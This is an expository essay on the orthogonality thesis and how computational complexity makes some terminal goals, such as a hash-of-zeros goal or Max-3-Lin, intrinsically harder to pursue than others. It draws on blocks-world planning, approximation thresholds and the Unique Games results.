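# Can computational complexity make some terminal goals intrinsically harder to pursue?

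## The orthogonality thesis and its exception for intractable goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. A terminal goal, also called a final goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. A very intelligent machine might therefore care about curing diseases, or only about the number of paperclips in the world. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a very intelligent system will have sensible aims, which is why the thesis matters for AI safety.

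The strongest version of the orthogonality thesis makes an exception for goals that are themselves too hard to compute. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and another wants a cryptographic hash of the state of the world to be zero. (A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits that looks random. Its designers intend that nobody can work backwards from a desired string to a file that produces it.) The first agent can start by buying wire, while the second can do little except guess. So computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, does seem to make one terminal goal harder to pursue than another. People who argue about the exception often confuse this with the separate question of whether it makes the second agent any less intelligent.

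### Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) drew intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph and held that possible agents can sit more or less anywhere on it. He deliberately uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because his argument requires only that the man could plan with perfect skill to satisfy it.

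Bostrom added some conditions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might have no room for very complex motivations, since these take up memory. An agent arguably has a set of motivations only if they connect to how it makes decisions, and that connection takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing, even if they already knew how to build the intelligence. None of these conditions concerns how hard a goal is to achieve, so none of them rules out the hash agent.

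The hash goal also satisfies Stuart Armstrong's conditions, which is more surprising because he set out to find exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes at the start that the thesis is false if taken literally. His neatest counterexample is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. (A Gödel statement is a true sentence of arithmetic that a given reasoning system cannot prove.) The statement it has to prove changes whenever it becomes more intelligent. Other agents want to be much less efficient, or want to impress people who want them to be less efficient. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to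 look up each time it checks what its goal is. For the remaining goals, he defends a narrower thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". Neither exclusion covers the hash goal, since it doesn't refer to anyone's intelligence and can be written on one line.

Armstrong allows that an intelligence could have a hopeless goal. It could want to disprove modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, and would try to do that. But Armstrong's test of intelligence is whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, and he argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe in some goal that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve. He finds that claim contrary to everything we know about human nature, yet the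 hash goal is one that such a society would fail to achieve. It is therefore a counterexample to Armstrong's thesis if an efficient agent must succeed at its own goal, but not if the agent only needs skills that would serve a great variety of goals. Armstrong's definition of an AI, with its "varied and general situations", suggests he had the second meaning in mind, but he does not draw the distinction, and his argument depends on it.

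Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, makes an exception for intractable goals in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment. The weak form of the thesis is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form is that an agent pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond the computational tractability of that goal, which the entry summarizes as "the agent is as tractable as the goal." Such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient, or blind to some fact about itself.

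Yudkowsky imagines an alien that credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people make. Working out how to earn the money would not be especially hard. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for plans that produce many. They would also keep themselves fed, since they need to eat to keep making paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can reason the same way, so it ought to be at least as good at the job as people who do it for money. If the alien instead offered to pay whenever the hash of the quantum state of the universe is zero, we could not work out how to earn anything. The same is true of an offer to pay for a table on which the number of apples is both even and odd.

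The test compares two agents with the same task and the same resources, a hireling who wants the payment and a believer who wants the outcome itself. Under strong orthogonality, the best possible believer scores at least as high as the best possible hireling on $U$, the rule that scores outcomes. Anything that makes $U$ hard to compute affects both agents, so it drops out of the comparison. This makes the thesis hard to refute with complexity theory alone, because a proof that $U$ is intractable shows that both agents do badly but doesn't change the gap between them.

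This exception could make the thesis look true by definition, so Yudkowsky limits "tractability" to the search for outward actions that bring about outward results. If some goals were especially hard to keep, so that an agent had to devote substantial resources to making sure it went on wanting $U$, or to building successors that want $U$, Yudkowsky says outright that this would contradict the thesis. A commenter on Arbital objected that the argument from tractability seems to concern how hard different goals are to accomplish, when the question was how hard they are to hold. This is a fair complaint about the argument. The alien test holds fixed the difficulty of accomplishing a goal and measures any added difficulty of holding it, but gives no reason to think that the added difficulty is zero.

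One family of goals fails the alien test. Yudkowsky's example is "make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". The hireling already meets that condition because it works for money, but the believer has to change its own motives. The thesis excludes such goals because they dictate how the agent must think, whereas ordinary goals specify only results. Armstrong's exclusion of goals that mention the agent's intelligence overlaps with this one but is broader. It also covers the goal of impressing lovers of inefficiency, which passes the alien test. That goal concerns other people's opinions, an ordinary kind of result, and a hireling paid to win those opinions would also have to slow down.

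### Utility functions, policies and decision processes

Most formal work on these questions gives a goal one of two mathematical shapes.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. You can move the zero point or change the size of the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the preferences stay the same, so raw scores can't be compared across agents. If the paperclip agent scores a million and the hash agent scores 65, we can't tell which did better. To say that an agent does badly, you need a benchmark on its own scale, such as the best score any agent could get or the score another agent gets on the same goal.

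A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Policies are what an agent searches through when it plans.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities of moving between states. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent tries to make the total large. For example, suppose a workshop is either stocked with wire or empty, and each day the agent can order wire or make clips. If it orders when the shop is empty, wire arrives by the next day with probability 0.9. If it makes clips when the shop is stocked, it produces 100, and the wire runs out with probability 0.5. The reward is the number of clips made. The best policy is to order when the shop is empty and make clips when it is stocked. On average, the wire lasts two days and restocking takes about 1.1, so the policy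 yields 200 clips every 3.1 days, or about 64 a day.

If the reward changes to one point for each day the shop stands empty, while the states, actions and probabilities stay the same, the best policy is to use up the wire and never order again. This illustrates the orthogonality thesis, since the reward is a separate component that you can replace without changing the model of the world. Armstrong remarks that the thesis would be trivially true for an agent built this way, with a utility function that its programmers write in. Neural networks and human beings have no separate component for a utility function, so he argues for these harder cases separately.

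### What makes a problem hard

Pursuing a goal can be treated as the computational problem of finding a policy with a high score, given a description of the world and a scoring rule. One can then ask how the computation required grows as the world gets bigger.

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size $n$ of its input. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Problems with such a method count as tractable, and the yes-or-no questions among them make up the class *P*. This convention is rough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that it classes a method that takes $n^{1000}$ steps as feasible and one that takes $2^{0.000001n}$ steps as infeasible, although the second is far quicker at any input size people care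 about.

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers come with evidence that you can check in polynomial time. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to decide whether any tour visits every city on a list within a given total length. You can check a proposed tour quickly by adding up the distances. The naive way to find one is to try every possible order, and 20 cities have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. In 1962 the mathematician Richard Bellman published a method that takes around $2^n n^2$ steps for $n$ cities, or about 420 million for 20 cities. That is far fewer steps, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of cities.

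A *reduction* from problem A to problem B turns every question about A into a question about B in polynomial time. Any fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would solve every problem in NP quickly. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, and whether one exists is the question of whether P equals NP. The question was still open in late November 2026, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). His confidence had fallen from 97 to 95 per cent when AI systems refuted a related conjecture, then risen to 96 when they proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

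People often explain "NP-hard" as "takes exponential time". The Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted, supported this shorthand by making a precise version of the claim for one NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, showed that the exponent can grow more slowly than the number of variables, so the hypothesis is wrong. 3-SAT is still NP-hard, and the new method is neither polynomial nor a practical tool. OpenAI also published a subexponential method, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from its parameters that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

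Two features of these definitions matter when we apply them to goals. First, they describe the *worst case*, which is the time a method takes on the hardest input of size $n$. Typical inputs can be much easier. Fortnow (2025), in *AI and Intro Theory*, tells students that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP), and that a proof of NP-completeness, once a reason to give up, is now a reason to try other approaches. Second, the definitions apply to infinite families of questions. Finding the shortest tour of whatever cities come up is such a family, but finding the shortest tour of 20 particular cities is a single question, which a trivial program can answer by printing the right tour. An agent with one goal in one world looks more like the single question.

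### The hash goal in numbers

Yudkowsky's hash goal concerns the quantum state of the whole universe, which no agent inside the universe could record, so the agent could not check even one guess. In an easier version that is more useful for arithmetic, the agent controls a file and wants the file's SHA-512 hash, a string of 512 bits, to begin with as many zeros as possible.

If the hash behaves like a string of coin flips, each new version of the file has one chance in $2^k$ of starting with $k$ zeros, so the agent needs about $2^k$ tries on average. Ten zeros take about a thousand tries, twenty take a million and forty take a trillion. A machine that makes a trillion tries a second would reach about 65 zeros in a year. A machine twice as fast would reach 66, and one a thousand times faster would reach 75. All 512 zeros would take around $10^{154}$ tries, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$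 atoms in the observable universe.

A paperclip agent with twice the wire and factories can make roughly twice as many clips, at least until the iron runs out. Its utility grows in proportion to its resources, while the hash agent's utility grows with the logarithm of its resources.

Bitcoin is close to a real-world version of the paying alien for hashes. It pays people for finding inputs whose hash, under a sister function of SHA-512, falls below a target, which in practice means that the hash starts with a long run of zeros. A winning hash needed about 32 leading zero bits in 2009 and about 79 by 2025. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, so capable people with strong incentives and warehouses of special-purpose chips added only 47 bits while the difficulty rose more than a hundred-trillionfold.

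But the shape of the curve depends on how one scores the goal. Suppose the agent counts successes, as in Yudkowsky's wording, where the hash should be zero "as often as possible". The expected number of all-zero hashes in $N$ tries is $N/2^{512}$, which is proportional to resources, as with paperclips, but comes to about $10^{-135}$ successes a year on the machine above. A goal can therefore be intractable because success grows slowly with resources or because it grows steadily from almost nothing.

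The $2^k$ figure also assumes that no method beats guessing, which no one has proved. If P equalled NP, there would be a general shortcut for searches like this one, where checking an answer is easy and finding one is hard. Even if P does not equal NP, a particular hash function might have a weakness of its own. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but the standard hash functions are probably safe. The companies say the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and one of those standards is a signature scheme built on hash functions, including SHA-512. Still, the weaknesses they found lie in the underlying mathematics and "have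 always existed". A goal that everyone considers intractable may likewise have been tractable all along, and a cleverer agent might discover this.

This is why a low score is poor evidence of low ability. A competent hash agent would study cryptanalysis and seek faster chips, cheap electricity and the money to pay for both. Reaching these instrumental goals takes the same planning skill as a paperclip agent needs to reach its own. In a reversed version of the alien test, the hash agent is offered an hour of supercomputer time for every thousand paperclips. It should make as many paperclips as an agent that values them for their own sake, because the computing time would help it find the next zero. It would match the paperclip agent on every task it could be hired for, but on its own goal it would reach only 65 or 75 zeros out of 512 because SHA-512 makes further zeros so hard to find.

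The hireling is better off in one respect, because he can see that the alien's offer is hopeless and do something else with his life. The believer wants nothing except its intractable goal, which in everyday terms is a miserable position. But on the scale the thesis uses, there is still no gap between the two, because walking away does not get the hireling a single extra zero.

### Four ways for a goal to be harder

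"Some goals are harder than others" can mean at least four things, and only one of them is a problem for strong orthogonality.

Holding one goal rather than another can make an agent less efficient, over and above the work of achieving the goal. The agent might have to keep checking that its own parts have not drifted towards an easier aim, or the goal might take up memory that it could use for thinking. In a mild case that Bostrom describes, an agent has an instrumental reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will hardly ever affect a decision. This kind of loss affects an agent that holds the goal as a terminal goal but not one hired to pursue it, so a large loss would contradict the strong orthogonality thesis. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's doubts about orthogonality are of this kind, as is the rival "obliqueness thesis",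 on which intelligence and goals are partly entangled.

A goal can be hard to *specify or instil* because designers lack the information they need to do so. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. One possible explanation is that human-like values have a greater description length, meaning that they take more bits to write down. But the orthogonality thesis claims only that a suitable agent exists among all possible designs, so it can be true even if every goal worth having is extremely difficult to put into a machine. Critics sometimes complain that the thesis is therefore little help in predicting which AI systems people will build. They are right, and Armstrong largely agrees. He sees its main use to designers as a warning that high intelligence will not produce good goals by itself.

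A goal can be hard to *learn to achieve* because learning takes a great deal of experience. An example is opening a lock that requires the correct sequence of twenty left or right turns and gives no sign of progress until it opens. There are about a million sequences, and an agent that starts out ignorant will have to try a good part of them, however long it thinks between attempts. If the lock clicked after each correct turn, twenty or so attempts would be enough. Strictly speaking, the agent lacks experience rather than computation, so the wording of the exception does not cover this case, but the alien test does. A safe-cracker hired to open the lock would need just as many tries as one who wanted to open it for its own sake, so the difficulty is not a counterexample to the thesis.

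Last, a goal can be hard to *achieve* because the search for good actions takes too much computation. Strong orthogonality makes an exception for this kind of difficulty, however much of it exists. How much exists depends on what counts as an intractable goal. The hash goal is a very pure case, since a near miss gives no information about where to look next. An agent that wants the shortest possible delivery routes also faces a hard problem, in this case an NP-hard one, but unlike the hash agent it can usually find a route nearly as good as the best one.

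## Goals whose best outcomes are hard to compute

The hash goal is unusual, but ordinary goals can be hard too, and two goals in the same world can differ greatly in difficulty. AI planning researchers found a clear example in the early 1990s using toy blocks.

### Toy blocks

In the *blocks world*, a standard test problem in AI planning, blocks stand in stacks on a table with room for all of them. The agent moves one block at a time, always one with nothing on top of it, onto the table or another uncovered block. Its goal is an arrangement, such as "a on b, and b on c".

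An agent that only wants the arrangement has an easy task. It can spread all the blocks out on the table and then build the stacks it wants from the bottom up. As Gupta and Nau (1992) point out in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, this takes at most $2m$ moves for $m$ blocks, and working out the plan takes hardly more time than reading the problem. They then prove that the problem is NP-hard if the agent wants the arrangement in as few moves as possible, even though the blocks, the table and the legal moves are the same.

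The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose a sits on c and d sits on e, and the agent wants a on e and d on c. Each upper block is in the other's way, so the agent has to put one of them on the table first, and it needs three moves although only two blocks are out of place. A single deadlock is easy to break. In a large problem, one block can take part in many deadlocks, and moving it to the table may break several at once. To use the fewest moves, the agent has to find the smallest set of blocks that breaks every deadlock when moved to the table. This is as hard as *feedback arc set*, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest arrows to delete from a network so that no path along the arrows leads back to its start.

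If $q$ blocks are already in their final positions, along with everything beneath them, the shortest plan has $m - q + r$ moves. Each of the $m - q$ misplaced blocks has to move at least once, and $r$, the only part that is hard to find, is the smallest number of extra moves that will break the deadlocks. A simple method moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can, and otherwise puts any deadlocked block on the table. No block moves more than twice, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, wrote versions of such methods that handle ten thousand blocks in a second, and found that their plans are on average much closer to the shortest than the factor of two suggests.

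The difficulty also depends on which arrangement the agent wants. If it wants every block on the table, no deadlock can arise, and the shortest plan moves each stacked block once. Experts sometimes misjudge which goals are hard. Gupta and Nau asked several prominent planning researchers whether finding the shortest plan gets easier when the goal specifies where every block must go. Some thought this case was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously hard. It is just as hard as the general case.

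A goal is hard or easy only relative to a particular kind of world, and changing the world can affect the difficulty more than changing the goal. If the table has limited space and the blocks come in different sizes, the shortest plan for some arrangements is exponentially long, so even an agent that knew the plan could not carry it out in a reasonable time.

### Easy to score, hard to maximise

A goal can be hard to pursue even if it is simple to evaluate. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed MDPs that show this. In one of them, the state includes a 3-SAT formula with $n$ true-or-false variables and $n$ conditions. The agent first chooses whether to give up, for a reward of 0.5, or go on. If it goes on, it sets the variables one by one and gets a reward of 1 if they satisfy every condition and 0 otherwise.

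Scoring a finished attempt is easy because it only requires checking each condition. Feng and Zhong prove that circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can compute both the rewards and the transitions, so these are among the easiest computations that complexity theorists study. But the best achievable value is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0.5 if it has none, so computing that value means solving 3-SAT. The agent's first decision is equally hard, because the agent should continue exactly when a solution exists.

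If the states, actions and transitions stay the same but the reward becomes one point for each variable that ends up true, the best policy is to go on and choose "true" every time, without reading the formula. Both rewards are easy to score, but changing from the first to the second turns an NP-complete problem into a trivial one.

A goal can be easy to pursue even when its best achievable value is hard to compute. In another of Feng and Zhong's MDPs, the agent evaluates the gates of a logic circuit and earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. A very simple rule for choosing the next gate is optimal. To predict the reward, however, the agent would have to work out the whole circuit in advance. That takes only polynomial time, but most researchers believe that parallel hardware would not speed it up much. The agent can therefore act optimally without knowing whether it will earn the reward.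 Only the difficulty of finding good actions matters for the orthogonality thesis.

Finding the very best actions is too strict a test, because most goals fail it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has to route lorries and schedule machines, and both problems are NP-hard in general. If "intractable" means that the exact maximum is hard to find, then the exception in strong orthogonality covers paperclips as well as hashes and doesn't distinguish between them. A more informative test is how close to the maximum an agent can get in a reasonable time.

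### How close an efficient agent can get

Imagine a panel of switches, each of which can be up or down, and a large pile of cards. Each card names three switches and marks a position for each. Four agents can set the switches however they like, and each wants to satisfy as many cards as possible, but they disagree about what satisfies a card:

- The *single* agent wants the first switch on the card to be in its marked position.
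- The *pair* agent wants the first two switches to be in different positions from each other, whatever the marks.
- The *parity* agent wants an odd number of the three switches to be in their marked positions.
- The *clause* agent wants at least one of the three to be in its marked position.

For each switch, the single agent can count the cards that name it first and go with the majority. The other three goals are NP-hard to maximise. Complexity theorists know them as Max-Cut (divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups), Max-3-Lin (satisfy as many three-variable parity equations as possible) and Max-3-SAT.

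An agent that flips a coin for each switch satisfies half the cards on average if its goal is pair or parity. For the clause goal it satisfies seven-eighths, since all three switches are wrong only one time in eight. Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method for parity or clauses can guarantee noticeably more than these shares of the best possible score. The *approximation threshold*, the fraction beyond which any better guarantee is NP-hard, is therefore 1/2 for parity and 7/8 for clauses.

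Håstad's argument for parity relies on a way to rewrite any proof of moderate length so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits will probably notice if the proof is wrong. Håstad designed a checker that reads three bits and looks only at their parity. Some proof of a true statement passes almost every such check, while no proof of a false statement passes much more than half of them. Each bit of the proof corresponds to a switch, and each possible check to a card. An agent that could always satisfy, say, 60 per cent of the cards when 99 per cent can be satisfied at once could therefore tell true statements from false ones, which is NP-hard.

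If some setting satisfies every card in the parity goal, the agent can find it quickly by Gaussian elimination, the method taught at school for solving simultaneous equations. The goal is therefore easy for an agent that cares only about perfection, since it either finds a perfect setting or learns that there is none, in which case it doesn't mind what happens. The goal is hard for an agent that also values satisfying 99 per cent of the cards, because Gaussian elimination breaks down when even a few of the equations are wrong. With clauses, the goal is hard even for an agent that cares only about perfection, because finding a perfect setting is 3-SAT.

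The pair agent can do much better than coin flips, thanks to a method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995. It assigns each switch an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and chooses the arrows so that the two switches in each pair point in directions as nearly opposite as possible. Finding the best arrows is a *semidefinite program*, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. The method then slices the space in two at random through the centre, and sets the switches up on one side and down on the other. Two arrows at an angle $\theta$ land on opposite sides with probability $\theta/\pi$, while their card adds $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ to the score of the arrow problem. Even at the worst possible angle, the ratio of the two is

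$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2} \approx 0.878.$$

A switch's up and down positions can be represented by two opposite arrows, so the best score with arrows is at least as high as the best score with switches. The method therefore achieves, on average, at least 0.878 of the best possible score. For three decades, no one knew whether an efficient method could do better. Håstad proved only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard.

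### The Unique Games theorem

In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would settle the matter. It concerns systems of equations such as $x_i - x_j = c \pmod p$, where each variable takes one of $p$ values. Such a system is called a *unique game* because the value of one variable in an equation determines the value of the other. If all the equations can hold at once, you can find a solution easily by guessing the value of one variable, using the equations to work out the others, and changing the guess if you reach a contradiction. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard if a few equations have to fail. Under his conjecture, for any small $\delta$, there is a $p$ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where a fraction $1-\delta$ of the equations can hold at once from systems where at most a fraction $\delta$ can.

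*Optimal Algorithms and Inapproximability Results for Every CSP?* (Raghavendra, 2008) shows what Khot's conjecture would imply for all constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs), which include the four panel goals. In a CSP, each switch has a fixed number of positions, and the score comes from a fixed menu of rules that each depend on only a few switches. Let $U(c)$ be the highest score that an efficient agent can guarantee on panels where the best possible score is $c$. Raghavendra proved that if the conjecture holds, a single type of semidefinite program determines $U(c)$ for every menu, to within any small error. He also gave a method that achieves this score. Like Goemans and Williamson's method, it starts with arrows and random directions, but it then searches a large family of rules for turning arrows into switch positions and keeps the one that works best.

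This theorem is probably complexity theory's closest thing to a general law connecting a goal's content with how hard it is to achieve. A rule on the menu can give any score from −1 to 1, so the agent can mildly like some patterns and strongly dislike others. Many sums of small local preferences fit this form. The theorem doesn't cover goals with conditions that the agent may never break, or menus that grow with the panel. Its small error can also make the ratio uninformative when some scores are negative.

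On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture, found by one of its unreleased models, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that nobody seemed to have understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, and described the proof's central code as "alien craziness". According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which catalogues new techniques in OpenAI's release, the Lean files cover the full statement and include a new formal proof of Håstad's parity result. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists a direct proof, from the same release, that guaranteeing more than 0.878 of the optimum for Max-Cut is NP-hard.

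Raghavendra's result no longer depends on the conjecture, but all these thresholds depend on P and NP being different, which was still unproved in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on Computational Complexity on 3 December, Lance Fortnow writes that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". But Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) that Aaronson now feels "in my bones" that a proof that they differ is not far off. If P equals NP, the thresholds disappear, though Fortnow points out that the resulting algorithm might be too slow to use. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect the thresholds, because they concern only polynomial time.

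### When 99 per cent is possible

Suppose each agent faces panels on which the best setting satisfies 99 per cent of the cards by its own standard. In the pair agent's worst case, every pair of arrows is separated by the same angle $\theta$, with $(1-\cos\theta)/2 = 0.99$. That makes $\theta$ about 168.5 degrees, so the random slice separates a pair with probability $168.5/180$, or 93.6 per cent. By the Unique Games theorem, no efficient agent can guarantee noticeably more. The strongest earlier proofs left a wide gap between this figure and the guarantees they could rule out. *Improved NP-Inapproximability for 2-Variable Linear Equations* (Håstad, Huang and colleagues, 2017) ruled out only guarantees above about 98.6 per cent, for a slightly broader goal in which some pairs should match and others should differ.

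The parity agent can't be sure of doing noticeably better than 50 per cent, and the clause agent can't be sure of much more than 87.5 per cent. The last column of the table below gives the share of the possible gain over coin flips that each agent can secure. For the pair agent, this is $(93.6-50)/(99-50)$, or 89 per cent.

| Goal | Coin flips | Best possible | Efficient guarantee | Share of best | Share of gain over chance |
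|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Pair | 50% | 99% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 89% |
| Clause | 87.5% | 99% | 87.5% | 88.4% | about 0% |
| Parity | 50% | 99% | 50% | 50.5% | about 0% |

The clause goal is harder than the pair goal, although their thresholds are almost equal (0.875 and 0.878). The pair agent can secure most of what planning could add to the result of coin flips, while the clause agent can be sure of almost no improvement on that result. The clause agent's threshold is high only because its cards are easy to satisfy by chance.

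The pair agent does better as the share of cards that can be satisfied together approaches 100 per cent. If a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cards must fail, it loses about $0.64\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev showed that an efficient method can keep the loss to the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for any goal defined on two switches at a time. When 99.99 per cent of the cards are satisfiable, the pair agent can be sure of satisfying 99.4 per cent, while the parity agent can still be sure of only 50 per cent.

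These figures are guarantees for the worst panels, and an agent may do far better on the panels it meets. They also apply equally to an agent hired to pursue the goal and one that values it for its own sake, so they don't refute strong orthogonality. But they do show that the exception to strong orthogonality isn't limited to strange goals like hashing. "Make these switches differ" and "make an odd number of these switches match" sound about equally ordinary, yet an efficient agent can guarantee most of the possible gain on the first and almost none on the second.

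### One set of preferences, two ratios

The standard measure in this field is a solution's share of the best possible score, but that share depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

Suppose a museum has corridors that meet at junctions, and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there. Two managers both insist that every corridor be watched. One wants to use as few guards as possible, and the other wants as many junctions as possible to be free of guards. With $n$ junctions, the number of free junctions is $n$ minus the number of guards, so the managers always prefer the same plans, and by the same margin. They would make the same choices even if they didn't know which museum they were going to be given, because nothing they do affects $n$.

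Complexity theorists call the first manager's problem *minimum vertex cover*. A simple method is to put guards at both ends of an unwatched corridor and repeat until every corridor is watched. Any acceptable plan needs a guard on at least one end of each corridor chosen this way, so the method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. Håstad had proved this only for factors below 7/6.

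The second manager's problem is *maximum independent set*, which asks for as many junctions as possible with no corridor joining any two of them. If there are $n$ junctions, leaving a single one free achieves at least $1/n$ of the maximum. Efficient methods can't guarantee much more unless P = NP, because David Zuckerman, strengthening earlier work by Håstad, showed in 2006 that guaranteeing a share of $1/n^{1-\varepsilon}$ is NP-hard for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

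So the two managers want the same thing, but one has a problem with a respectable approximation guarantee and the other has one of the hardest approximation problems known. In a museum with 1,000 junctions that needs 500 guards, putting a guard at every junction uses exactly twice the minimum, which meets the first manager's guarantee. It scores zero for the second manager, because it leaves none of the 500 possible junctions free.

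Blocks-world planning has the same ambiguity. An agent can count all its moves or only the $r$ extra moves, and both counts rank the plans for any given problem in the same order. The simple method is always within a factor of two of the best plan if the agent counts all moves, but no efficient method can guarantee any fixed factor if it counts only the extra ones. The second claim follows from another result in OpenAI's collection, which proves the same for a version of feedback arc set that deletes nodes instead of arrows, because a standard translation turns either version into the other.

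The pair agent's goal changes in the same way if it counts the cards it fails, although its switches end up in the same positions whichever way it counts. When the best setting fails 1 per cent of the cards, the Goemans–Williamson method fails up to 6.4 per cent, about six times as many, and when the best setting fails 0.01 per cent, the method can fail 0.64 per cent, about 64 times as many. The factor keeps growing as the best setting's failure rate approaches zero. The collection lists a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor is NP-hard for this version of the goal, *Min-UnCut*.

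### Which measures belong to the goal

If a measure of difficulty changes when we move the zero point or change the unit, it describes our arbitrary choice of scale. Approximation ratios change when we move the zero point, so we can't conclude from the ratios 0.878, 7/8 and 2 alone that one terminal goal is harder than another. Raw shortfalls have the same problem because they change with the unit.

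The claim that finding a best plan is NP-hard passes the test, because the best plan is the same on every scale. Statements about which outcomes an agent can secure also pass, such as "where some setting satisfies 99 per cent of the cards, an efficient agent can be sure of satisfying 93.6 per cent". Raghavendra's curve $U(c)$ combines all the statements of this kind for a given goal. Relabelling the scores relabels the curve's axes, but the curve still describes the same outcomes. It would be equally true for both museum managers that an efficient agent can avoid using more than twice as many guards as necessary.

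The share of the gain over chance also passes, because moving the zero point cancels out in the subtraction and changing the unit cancels out in the division. It is the most useful of these measures for comparing two goals, but what counts as "chance" depends on how we list the agent's options. Flipping a coin for each switch is a natural baseline for a panel, but random behaviour in a factory has no equally natural definition. The share also varies within a single goal. The pair agent secures 89 per cent of the gain when the best setting satisfies 99 per cent of the cards, but its guaranteed share falls towards zero on panels where the best setting satisfies barely more than half.

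Some changes to a utility function look like changes of scale but alter the goal. In Feng and Zhong's 3-SAT world, the agent can always get at least half of the best reward by giving up. If giving up were worth 0.9 instead, the agent could always get at least 90 per cent, and the three outcomes would stay in the same order. But the agent would now give up unless it was more than 90 per cent sure of finding a solution, rather than more than 50 per cent sure. Because it would make different choices under uncertainty, it would have a different goal. If we instead subtract 0.5 from every outcome, the agent behaves as before, but the reward it can secure by giving up falls from half of the best to zero.

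The two ways of scoring the hash agent in the previous section differ in the same way. A year's work secures about an eighth of the possible gain over chance if leading zeros count, but almost none of it if only a hash of all zeros counts. Shifting the zero point or changing the unit can't turn one score into the other, so these are different goals, and the all-or-nothing goal really is harder.

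## Whether worst-case hardness limits real agents

If a goal is NP-hard to optimise, an agent that has it may seem to be at a disadvantage. But the argument for this needs several more premises:

1. Optimising the goal is NP-hard.
2. The problems the agent actually meets are about as hard as the worst ones.
3. By the agent's own standard, anything short of the optimum is much worse.
4. The agent has to solve each problem in the form in which it arrives.
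5. An agent that does badly at its own goal is less capable than other agents.

Complexity theorists can prove the first premise. The others are claims about the world, and each of them often fails.

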